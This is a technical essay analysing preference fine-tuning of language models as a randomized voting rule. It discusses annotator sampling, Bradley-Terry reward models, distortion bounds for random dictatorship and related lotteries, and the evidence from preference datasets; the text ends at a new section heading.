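# Random Assignment of Annotators in Preference Fine-Tuning as a Randomized Voting Rule

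## How preference labels are collected and what counts as a voting rule

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model can already produce many different responses to the same prompt, and its developers use human judgements to make the preferred ones more probable. Usually, a person called an annotator reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to adjust a model using a large number of these comparisons.

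Annotators disagree, often for good reasons, and the model cannot please all of them. Social choice theory has long studied mathematically how to turn a group's conflicting preferences into one decision. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey recent work applying it to language models. They point out that the usual methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a single shared judgement. Without these assumptions, training amounts to a way of counting votes, where the voters are the annotators who happened to receive the comparisons.

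### One comparison, from prompt to fine-tuned model

MultiPref, an open preference dataset, includes a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One candidate response is a 356-word discussion of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word answer that it depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair to illustrate disagreement over length. In the usual pipeline, a single annotator gets such a pair and picks one response, so the developers never learn what anyone else would have picked.

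In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent each comparison as a prompt, two responses and a label Z, which is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The standard assumption is that Z equals 1 with probability p(a beats b), the win rate of response a over response b in the whole population, so one annotator's label is a random draw from the population's opinions. Liu and colleagues remark that the field has relied on this assumption more or less unconsciously. They offer an alternative in which an annotator is sometimes inattentive and flips a coin, which moves every win rate towards one half. For example, if the true win rate is 0.9 and annotators are careful 80% of the time, the first response wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of its labels.

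The developers next fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Nearly always they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links choices to utilities:

p(a beats b) = σ(β × (u(a) − u(b))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here u(a) is the utility of response a, and β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Mistakes are more likely when the two responses have similar utilities. At β = 5, a person whose utilities differ by 0.5 picks the better response 92% of the time, and a person whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. At β = 50, the second person picks the better response more than 99% of the time.

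Fitting means choosing the scores r that make the observed labels most probable, which is to say the scores that maximise the log-likelihood

Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

with one term for each comparison. β has dropped out because the scores can absorb it by stretching. Each term pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and it pushes harder the less the current scores predicted the label. With only two responses, of which a wins a share q of the comparisons, the sum peaks where r(a) − r(b) = log(q / (1 − q)); a 75% win rate gives a gap of about 1.1. (With many responses, ample data and no restriction on the scores, the ranking follows the Borda score, a response's average win rate against the others.) The formula has no place for the annotator's identity. Two labels from one person count exactly as much as two labels from strangers.

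The Bradley-Terry model plays two roles in this literature. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that person's own utilities. The training pipeline fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's labels, as though they all came from one representative user. An average of many sigmoid curves is generally not a sigmoid curve, so this single model can misdescribe the population even if each person's choices follow Bradley-Terry.

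The last step changes the language model itself. Its behaviour, which researchers call its policy and write as π, assigns a probability to every possible response. The developers look for the policy that maximises

(average score of its responses) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference fine-tuning, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. Without the penalty the policy would chase the reward model's errors into text nobody wanted. In the ideal case the solution has a simple form: π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / λ). A score gap of 1.1 then multiplies the odds of the better-scoring response by 3 if λ = 1, and by about 59,000 if λ = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues warn for this reason that an aggregation error which looks minor in the scores can become large in the policy.

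Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons instead of fitting a separate reward model. The best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref × exp(r / λ). Solving for r shows that any policy π is the best policy for the reward λ × log(π / π_ref), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and DPO maximises the same log-likelihood with these scaled log-ratios in place of the scores. (The DPO literature writes β for λ, which is not the β above.) Gölz and colleagues therefore treat RLHF and DPO as equivalent in their analysis.

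### How many people judge each comparison

One label per comparison is common in open datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones that have one annotator per prompt: HH, Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data, and PRISM, which concentrates on conversations about values. LMArena (2025), whose public website lets visitors compare anonymous models, released about 140,000 conversations in which each row is a single vote. The voters write their own prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page reports that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. A second vote on the same pair of responses is therefore very rare.

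Several newer datasets collect more annotations per item. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report in *ResponseRank* that MultiPref has four for every pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. NVIDIA requests three to five for its HelpSteer series, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) document the third edition in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

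| Dataset | Size | Labels per comparison | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 comparisons | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Arena 140K | about 140,000 votes | 1 | LMArena |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | at least 10 annotators on 2,582 prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Kaufmann and colleagues |
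| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | Zhang and colleagues, *Diverging Preferences* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Wang and colleagues |

Community Alignment's creators call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators share a prompt. That seems too strong, since MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also have this feature, though Community Alignment goes well beyond either, with ten or more annotators on thousands of prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues used all four of MultiPref's labels to estimate the strength of each preference and took a majority vote to label the test set, but they drew one of the four at random as the training label, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". That is decent evidence of what researchers consider normal, though the large laboratories may collect their private data differently.

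When a pair has several labels, developers rarely train on them unchanged. *Diverging Preferences* describes a majority vote as the standard treatment. Wang and colleagues keep the three annotations that agree most with one another, discard the pair if those three lie more than two steps apart on the scale, and otherwise average and round them. After this filtering, they report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On unfiltered labels, Zhang and colleagues find 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The datasets and rating scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but filtering must account for much of the gap.

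Unfiltered labels are the relevant evidence for a pipeline with one annotator per comparison, because such a pipeline has no other labels that could reveal a dissenting one. *Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as divergent if its annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divergent. Based on a manual analysis of such pairs, the paper attributes most of the disagreement to taste in length, format or complexity, or to prompts with more than one sensible reading, and only a minority to annotators' errors. The exact shares are uncertain because three of the authors cross-checked only 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed with each other only moderately. The evidence is stronger that, on roughly a quarter to two fifths of pairs, a different annotator could easily have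 given a different label.

### Voting rules, lotteries and distortion

Gölz and colleagues formulate preference fine-tuning as a voting problem over a finite list of responses to one prompt. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and the *average utility* of a response is the mean of those utilities over the population. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over the responses, and its average utility is the expected average utility of a response drawn from it. A *voting rule* is any function that takes the collected comparisons and returns a lottery. A voting rule is *deterministic* if the lottery it returns always puts all the probability on a single response.

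The definition of a voting rule is deliberately broad. A ballot can be a single comparison between two responses that the voter did not select for comparison, rather than the favourite or full ranking that voters give in an ordinary election. For a given prompt, a fine-tuned policy is a lottery over responses, since the same prompt may get a different response each time. The whole process that turns labels into a policy is therefore a voting rule, whether or not its designers thought of it as one.

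Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, as if the policy could be optimized for each prompt without affecting the others. In a dataset with one label per prompt, each election would then have only one voter. Real reward models can still work with such data because they generalize from each prompt to similar ones, which the definitions do not account for.

*Distortion* measures how much average utility a rule can lose. For a particular population, divide the average utility of the best response by the average utility that the rule achieves in expectation; the distortion of the rule is the largest value this ratio can take over all populations. In symbols,

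dist(f) = sup over populations of [ max over x of AvgUtil(x) ] / AvgUtil(f).

The expectation in the denominator is taken over both the random choice of annotators and the final lottery. Gölz and colleagues take the limit of infinitely many annotators, but one can also study distortion with a fixed number of labels, including a single label. When a KL limit restricts the policy, they compare it with the best policy within that limit. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that for some population the rule delivers only a third of the achievable average utility. It does not measure how well the rule performs on populations one is likely to meet. Some authors use costs instead of utilities, in which case the ratio is inverted.

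Average utility is one measure among several. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response scores higher on Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). Anyone who cares about the worse-off half would also prefer the first response.

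### The running example

Take a prompt with two responses, A and B, and a population in which a small group cares a great deal and everyone else barely cares:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.05 |

For example, A could be a travel itinerary that covers wheelchair access, and B a slightly snappier one that leaves it out. A's average utility is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, and B's is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A is more than twice as good on average, although 90% of people prefer B.

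This verdict depends on comparing strengths of preference between people, which not everybody will accept. Much of the older work on distortion first puts everyone on a common scale. If each person's favourite response counts as 1 and their least favourite as 0, the 90% have utility 1 for B. The averages become 0.10 for A and 0.90 for B, so the majority's choice is better. The measured loss also depends on the zero point. Without this rescaling, adding the same positive amount to everyone's utility for both responses would leave A ahead by 0.055 but shrink the ratio between the averages, and therefore the loss.

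If annotators always pick the response they like more, the original and rescaled populations both produce 10% of labels for A and 90% for B, so no voting rule can distinguish them, even though A is better in one and B in the other. Bradley-Terry noise would make these two distinguishable, since people with a utility gap of only 0.05 would often pick A by mistake. But Halpern and colleagues note that one can always construct two populations with identical win rates and different average utilities, unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the utility gap.

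## Reading random annotator assignment as a voting mechanism

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes individual preference comparisons as votes, and the annotator's identity as "hidden context" that affects the label but is unavailable to the training procedure. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, extend the point to machine learning in general, arguing that loss functions act as implicit voting rules. To judge how good such a vote is, we first have to specify what is random in it.

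### From the population to a response

Take a list of prompts x₁, …, x_K, each with two candidate responses a_k and b_k. The mechanism has four steps:

1. For each prompt, the developers draw one person at random from the population.
2. That person picks a response according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, and the developers record the label Z_k.
3. Training turns the whole list of labels Z into a policy π_Z.
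4. A user sends a prompt x and receives a response y sampled from π_Z.

Before anyone draws an annotator, the probability that a future user who sends x will receive y is

P(y | x) = E[ π_Z(y | x) ],

where the expectation runs over the people drawn and the answers they give. (Training has some randomness of its own, such as the order of the data, which this definition holds fixed.) Gölz and colleagues also draw the pairs of responses at random and let one person answer several comparisons, but otherwise their mechanism is the same.

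Chance therefore enters through the draw of people, the noise in their answers and the sampling of responses. The effects of the draw and the noise are hard to separate in the resulting labels. In the running example at β = 50, the 90% who slightly prefer B pick A by mistake 7.6% of the time, so A gets about 17% of the labels instead of 10%. The mistaken labels, roughly 7 of those 17 percentage points, look the same as the labels from wheelchair users. In the extreme case given by Halpern and colleagues, a population of indifferent people and a population split evenly between passionate opponents both give each response 50% of the labels.

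Response sampling happens again at every request, while the draw and the mistakes happen once and their result then applies to everyone.

### A lottery over policies, or a policy that is a lottery

Suppose there are two prompts, one asking for an itinerary for Lisbon and one for Kyoto. Each has a response A that covers wheelchair access and a response B that does not, with the utilities of the running example. Annotators make no mistakes, and the model has separate scores for each prompt. With only one label on a prompt, the likelihood keeps rising as the winner's score moves further above the loser's, so in the limit the policy always returns the labelled response. (Real training stops well short of this limit.)

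The developers can give the two prompts to different annotators or to the same one:

| Assignment | Policy returns A for both | A for one, B for the other | B for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate annotator for each prompt | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| One annotator for both prompts | 10% | 0% | 90% |

These are lotteries over policies. Once the developers have made the draw, the resulting policy is deterministic, so a user who sends the Lisbon prompt twice gets the same response twice. A single fixed policy that returns A with probability 10% at every request is instead a lottery over responses, and a user who sends it the Lisbon prompt twice gets two different responses 18% of the time.

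Before the draw, all three arrangements give A a 10% chance on each prompt. They also have the same expected average utility, 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.0505 per prompt. Distortion is calculated from this expectation, so it is the same for all three. But the arrangements differ for a wheelchair user. With separate annotators, the finished model has an 81% chance of never offering the access information for either city, however often the user asks, whereas the mixing policy offers it about once in every ten requests.

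Independent draws average out over many prompts. Among 10,000 prompts like these, very nearly 10% would end up with A, although each prompt's result would still depend on its own annotator's choice. This averaging would not happen if one person labelled all 10,000.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a general version of this equivalence. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response. The expected utility that a policy gives each person, relative to choosing between two responses at random, then depends only on a vector they call the policy's impact. Since this dependence is linear, a lottery over policies gives everyone the same expected utility as a single policy whose impact equals the lottery's average. They show that a policy with random responses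 can match that average exactly or as closely as one likes.

Their result about ordinary training is more surprising. It concerns a reward model fitted to pooled labels, meaning labels from many annotators in one training set without identities. The resulting policy has the same impact as a procedure that draws a fresh annotator at every request and follows that annotator's choice. The proof is short. At the best fit the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, which means that

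Σ (model's choice probability − observed label frequency) × (feature difference) = 0,

summed over the comparisons. People's utilities are built from the same feature differences, so replacing the label frequencies with the model's probabilities changes nobody's expected utility. The match holds on average over all prompts. On a particular prompt the two procedures can still differ.

This would make pooled training and random assignment nearly the same thing, but it needs two conditions. The prompts that users send must have the same distribution as the training prompts. The policy must also choose each response with its fitted win probability, which in the notation used here means λ = 1 and a reference policy that is even between the two responses. A response with a 75% win rate then appears 75% of the time, just as if a random annotator had picked it. At λ = 0.1 it appears more than 99.99%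 of the time, and the resemblance to a random annotator is gone. (If there are also many labels on each prompt, the outcome of the draw becomes predictable too.)

### Annotators who are not the users

Gölz and colleagues draw annotators independently from the same population whose average utility they measure. In practice the annotators are often contractors and the users are the general public. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) list this mismatch among the main differences between elections and preference fine-tuning, and add that nothing guarantees which annotators see which responses.

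If wheelchair users make up 2% of the contractors but 10% of the users, the chance of a label for A on each prompt falls from 10% to 2%, and expected average utility falls from 0.0505 to 0.0461. If half of the contractors used wheelchairs, expected average utility would instead rise to 0.0725. An unrepresentative pool can therefore be better for users than a representative one if it overrepresents people who care a lot. However, the labels don't show whether it does, so this is of little use for recruiting annotators.

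The voting reading survives here, but with a different electorate: a bound on distortion now concerns the average utility of the contractors. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the related point that developers already set the voting weights, without saying so, when they decide who enters the labelling pool. The weights can even vary by prompt. MultiPref's practice of sending half of the labels to people with a relevant degree gives each subject its own electorate. (Only if the weights are the same everywhere, and annotators make no mistakes, do Wojtowicz and colleagues identify the procedure with a random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of one randomly drawn voter.)

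### Prompts that share a model

The two-prompt example treated each comparison as a separate election, as Gölz and colleagues do, but real reward models use the same weights for every prompt. Suppose the model has a single weight w for "covers wheelchair access", which it adds to A's score in both cities. If the Lisbon annotator picks A and the Kyoto annotator picks B, the log-likelihood is log σ(w) + log σ(−w), which peaks at w = 0. With λ = 1 and an even reference policy, the tuned policy then returns A half the time on both prompts, although separate elections would have given A to Lisbon and B to Kyoto. With one label for A on Lisbon and 99 for B on Kyoto, w = log(1/99), or about −4.6, and the policy returns A on the Lisbon prompt only 1% of the time, even though the only Lisbon annotator chose A.

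This is often desirable. People who need access information in Kyoto presumably need it in Lisbon too, and 100 voters are better than one. It goes wrong when the model treats two questions as similar and people don't. Halpern and colleagues describe a starker failure, where a reward model with restricted features ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers it. This can happen because the same few weights must fit all comparisons, and the unanimous comparison may have little influence on them.

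Dai and Fleisig treat the whole dataset as one election. The candidates are all possible prompt-response pairs, the voters are draws from a population, and the voting rule has to score candidates that no voter has seen. This seems to be the right description of what developers do, but it means that results about one prompt with a fixed list of responses no longer apply directly. Dai and Fleisig call it nontrivial to redefine distortion for this setting. Wojtowicz and colleagues' theorem does cover shared weights, but only for features that stay fixed during training. If training also changes the features, as it often does, they claim only an approximation.

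### Labels without a stable preference behind them

A voter in this mechanism has utilities, and the label reflects them, apart from noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labels often don't reflect such utilities. Drawing on decades of survey research, they distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes (answers from people who have no opinion), constructed preferences (opinions people form on the spot from whatever seems salient) and measurement artifacts, such as a misread task.

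In one example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the shares don't carry over to labels in general. It is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM, because the reported rate is 20% of 683 similar pairs in the paper's main text but 55% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold.

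Their other dataset is *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts. In three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues consider the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differ by more than 30 points. One person rated one of the two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0. But in two of the three pairs the average ratings hardly changed (6.2 and 6.2, 48.2 and 49.3). When individual changes cancel out like this, they only add noise to the answers, which the mechanism already allows for. The reactor pair is more worrying because its average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording, or some real difference between the requests, shifted the ratings of the group as a whole.

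The paper's best-known figure is that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts, but this deserves some caution. In a simulation described in an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the classification of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%, while 17 and 11 together make 18.7%. Unless the simulation used fewer prompts, the 18.6% figure seems to combine the two comparisons, and the effect of filtering is closer to 11%. Removing half of the annotators is also a drastic filter.

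The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance over random sets of prompts that the same person rated. It never compares two ratings of the same prompt. *PluriHarms* deliberately uses prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so someone who carefully separates mild from severe requests within a theme can score as inconsistent, while someone who condemns the entire theme scores as consistent. That might partly explain why the consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The figure is good evidence that five-person majorities depend on who is in the pool, but weaker evidence that the excluded people had no preferences.

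If some labels are non-attitudes, the mechanism still runs, since training counts them like any others. But the inference from votes to welfare fails, because the more a win rate is made up of answers to questions people don't care about, the less it reflects anyone's utility.

### Disagreement as noise

On the rival reading, labels are noisy measurements rather than votes. Each comparison has a better response, annotators identify it imperfectly, and a dissenting label is an error. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, treat the win rate as the quantity to be learned. A defender of the noise reading can interpret this rate as the probability that an annotator chooses the better response.

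The standard view is plainly correct for many comparisons. If one response multiplies two numbers correctly and the other does not, the share of people who prefer the wrong answer shouldn't matter. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists the usual causes of such disagreement as inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, all of which better procedures can reduce. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticize the standard view, accept that it plausibly holds for many tasks with a clear difference in quality. The view also allows annotators to differ. One can add a reliability parameter for each person and a difficulty parameter for each comparison, and much of what looks like a difference in values may then turn out to be a difference in care.

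However, *Diverging Preferences* attributed fewer than 25% of disagreements to pure error in a small manual analysis, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

With one label per comparison, we can't tell which reading is right, because both predict the same frequencies. We can tell by asking the same annotator the same question twice. Suppose A's true win rate is 90%. Two different annotators then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on either reading. If annotators are interchangeable and dissent is random error, one person who answers twice also agrees with themselves 82% of the time. If annotators are voters with firm preferences, that figure is 100%. The test is therefore how much more often people agree with themselves than with each other, provided the second question comes late enough that they don't remember their first answer. Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency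 checks for a related reason. Even with no correct label to compare against, a company can use them to test whether an annotator is paying attention.

High self-agreement rules out random error but not consistent error. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "emotionally supportive" will misread the task the same way every time. Patterns across many items help distinguish this kind of error from real disagreement. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, and finds that one chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. A noise model can treat such habits as personal bias. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates these general tendencies from item difficulty and from interactions, which are predictable patterns in who agrees with whom.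 It argues that a single true answer is hard to defend when interactions are sizeable, and reports sizeable interactions in the same kind of task. This is suggestive at best for preference labels, since questions about what follows from a sentence leave less room for taste than questions about which itinerary is better.

Another test is to clarify the instructions, which should reduce disagreement that comes from confusion but leave most disagreement about values. Repeating items is probably the cheapest test to start with. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

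## A single random label as a random dictatorship, and its distortion

The simplest version of the mechanism has one prompt, two candidate responses and one annotator drawn at random from the population. The policy then always returns the response this annotator picked. If annotators make no mistakes, each response wins with probability equal to its share of supporters, so a response that 70% of people prefer wins 70% of the time. This rule is a random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. With only two responses, the annotator's pick is their favourite. If annotators make mistakes, response a wins with probability p(a beats b), the chance that a randomly drawn annotator picks a over b, whether or not the pick is a mistake.

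Social choice theorists have studied random dictatorship closely, partly because it gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences. Its distortion can be just under 3, grow with the number of responses, or have no limit, depending on the assumptions made about people's utilities.

### One random pair out of many responses

Most prompts have far more than two possible responses, and for these a single random label is no longer equivalent to random dictatorship. Random dictatorship asks one randomly chosen voter for the best option overall, whereas an annotator picks the better of two given responses. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these as a favourite query and a comparison query.

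Suppose there are m responses, the developers choose a pair uniformly at random, and one random annotator picks the winner. To win, response x has to be in the pair and then beat the other response. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so

P(x wins) = Σ over y ≠ x of [2 / (m(m − 1))] × p(x beats y) = (2/m) × (Borda score of x),

where the Borda score is x's average win rate against the other m − 1 responses. Social choice theorists call this lottery "probabilistic Borda". Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, define it for voters who submit full rankings, and prove that an option's chance of winning is proportional to its summed pairwise win probabilities. One label on one random pair produces the same lottery without anyone ranking anything.

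Zhao and colleagues give an example with three voters, whose rankings are X > Y > Z, X > Z > Y and Y > X > Z. Random dictatorship picks X with probability 2/3, Y with probability 1/3 and Z never. Probabilistic Borda picks them with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Z is nobody's favourite, but it wins under probabilistic Borda if the developers pair it with Y and draw the second voter.

Under the random-pair lottery, no response can win with probability greater than 2/m, because a Borda score can't exceed 1. Suppose everyone gives x a utility of 1 and every other response 0. Random dictatorship always picks x. The random-pair lottery picks x with probability 2/m and achieves 2/m of the available average utility, so its distortion is at least m/2. With ten responses, it loses four fifths of that utility even though everyone agrees that x is best.

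Random pairwise comparison can also do better than random dictatorship. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) construct a population with a good compromise that is nobody's favourite. In the ten-response case, the population splits into nine equal groups. Each group gives its own favourite a utility of 1, everyone gives the compromise slightly less than 1, and all other utilities are 0. Random dictatorship never picks the compromise and achieves about a ninth of the best average utility. If a random annotator instead compares a random pair, the compromise beats any rival with probability 8/9. It is therefore chosen 17.8% of the time overall, which lowers the ratio of the best average utility to the lottery's from about 9 to about 3.7. Neither lottery is always better, because asking for favourites is better at finding a response that everyone loves,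 while comparisons are better at finding one that everyone likes.

The pairs in real datasets are not uniformly random either, because a model usually generates the candidates. If the developers sample both candidates independently from the reference policy, a response that this policy produces 1% of the time appears in about 2% of pairs, so it can win at most about 2% of the comparisons even if everyone prefers it.

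### Preferences as distances

To get a finite bound on distortion, one has to restrict how strong one person's preferences can be relative to another's. Metric distortion does this by treating people and responses as points in a space. The cost of response x to person i is the distance d(i, x), or equivalently the utility is minus the distance. Distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Because these are costs, the ratio is inverted:

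metric distortion = sup over populations of (expected average cost of the rule's choice) / (lowest average cost of any response).

Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, prove a bound on the distortion of random dictatorship. With two responses, the proof takes only a few lines. Let X be the better response on average, W the worse one, D the distance between them, and q the share of people who prefer W.

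- Someone who prefers W is at least D/2 away from X, because D ≤ d(i, X) + d(i, W) ≤ 2 × d(i, X). The average cost of X is therefore at least qD/2.
- Switching from X to W adds nothing to the costs of people who prefer W, and at most D to the costs of everyone else. The average cost of W therefore exceeds that of X by at most (1 − q)D.

Dividing the extra cost by the minimum cost gives

cost(W) / cost(X) ≤ 1 + 2(1 − q)/q.

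Random dictatorship picks W with probability q, so its expected ratio is at most

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 + 2(1 − q)/q) = 3 − 2q.

If at least one of the n voters supports W, then q is at least 1/n, so the distortion is at most 3 − 2/n. Anshelevich and Postl show that this bound holds for any number of responses and that some populations reach it.

Majority rule's worst case is also a factor of 3, but it occurs on quite different populations. The table gives the largest possible ratio for each value of q. The last column is for a lottery that Anshelevich and Postl call proportional to squares, in which each response wins with probability proportional to the square of its number of supporters.

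| Share who prefer the worse response | Majority rule | Random dictatorship | Proportional to squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.98 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.80 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 1 | 2.40 | 1.72 |
| 50% (tie broken the wrong way) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.86 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

Majority rule is worst near a tie, when half the people are exactly at X and the other half are almost midway between the responses but lean towards W. Random dictatorship is instead worst when people nearly all agree. Suppose 99 of 100 people are exactly at X and one is almost midway but leans towards W. There is a 1% chance that this person is drawn and W is chosen, which leaves the other 99 people each at distance D from the chosen response.

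I̶n̶ ratio terms the two failures look equally bad, but the absolute losses are very different.

Random dictatorship raises the average cost by only about 1% of D near unanimity, and the ratio is high because the best response has an average cost close to zero. Majority rule can raise the average cost by half of D when the vote is nearly tied. For any q, random dictatorship adds at most q(1 − q)D, which is never more than a quarter of D. For preference labels I would put more weight on the absolute loss, since an occasional bad draw on a nearly unanimous question adds little to the average cost.

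Fain and colleagues measure the risk of a rare bad draw with squared distortion, the expected square of the cost ratio. In the example with 100 people, the ratio is 1 in 99 draws and 199 in the other, so the expected ratio is 2.98 but the expected square is 397. They also prove that squared distortion grows at least linearly with the number of options for any rule that uses only a fixed number of each voter's top choices.

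The worst cases all depend on voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two choices. Anshelevich and Postl call voters α-decisive if their distance to their favourite is at most α times their distance to their second choice. When all voters are α-decisive, the bound on random dictatorship's distortion falls to 2 + α − 2/n, which is below 2 if every voter is at zero distance from their favourite (α = 0). Without a restriction on decisiveness, no randomized rule can guarantee distortion below 2. The proportional to squares rule achieves exactly 2 when there are two responses.

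These guarantees don't extend to a single label on a random pair drawn from three or more responses. If everyone is at the same point as response x and the other responses are elsewhere, choosing x gives an average distance of zero. But a random pair from m responses leaves out x with probability 1 − 2/m, and another response then wins, so the distortion is infinite. Random dictatorship avoids this because the randomly chosen annotator picks a favourite from all m responses, and everyone's favourite is x.

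The metric assumption also changes the running example considerably. The wheelchair users' costs for A and B differ by 1, so the two responses must be at least 1 apart, and each other person's two costs must add up to at least 1. At best, the other 90% have costs of 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B. The average costs are then 0.4725 for A and 0.5275 for B, random dictatorship has an expected cost of 0.522, and the ratio is only 1.10. The gap between the averages is still 0.055, the same as with utilities, but it is smaller relative to the total because of the costs that the triangle inequality adds for people who hardly care.

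### Utilities that add up to one

The older approach keeps utilities but puts everyone's on the same scale. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) uses the common version, in which each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1 across the m responses.

With two responses, random dictatorship is close to optimal under this assumption. Its ratio is highest, at 1.52, when about 41% of people give the better response a utility of 1 and the other 59% value both at one half but lean towards the worse one. According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), no voting rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.5. Majority rule can again reach 3 near a tie.

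The distortion is much worse with many responses. Gkatzelis and colleagues report that random dictatorship has distortion of order m^(3/2), a result they credit to Ebadian and colleagues, whereas the best lotteries achieve order √m. The upper bound for random dictatorship follows from two estimates. Let s be the average utility of the best response, and let t(y) be the share of people whose favourite is y.

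- A favourite is worth at least 1/m to the person who holds it, since it is the largest of m numbers that add up to 1. The average utility of y is therefore at least t(y)/m. Random dictatorship picks y with probability t(y), so it achieves at least Σ t(y)²/m, which is at least 1/m². The ratio is at most s × m².
- People value their favourite at least as much as the best response. Let w(y) be the part of s that comes from people whose favourite is y. Both t(y) and the average utility of y are at least w(y), so random dictatorship achieves at least Σ w(y)², which is at least s²/m. The ratio is at most m/s.

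The bound s × m² is tighter for s below 1/√m, and m/s is tighter for larger s. Both equal m^(3/2) at s = 1/√m.

The following population comes within a constant factor of this bound. The responses other than the best one form three equal groups, F, G and H. A share 1/√m of people split their utility almost evenly between the best response and a favourite in G. Everyone else values a favourite in F and every response in H at about 3/m each, with the favourite barely ahead. If the favourites are spread evenly within each group, the best response has an average utility of about 1/(2√m), and random dictatorship achieves about 10.5/m², so the ratio is roughly m^(3/2)/21. The ratio is this large because nearly all draws pick someone who only slightly prefers their favourite, and hardly anyone else values that response.

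### Voters who make mistakes

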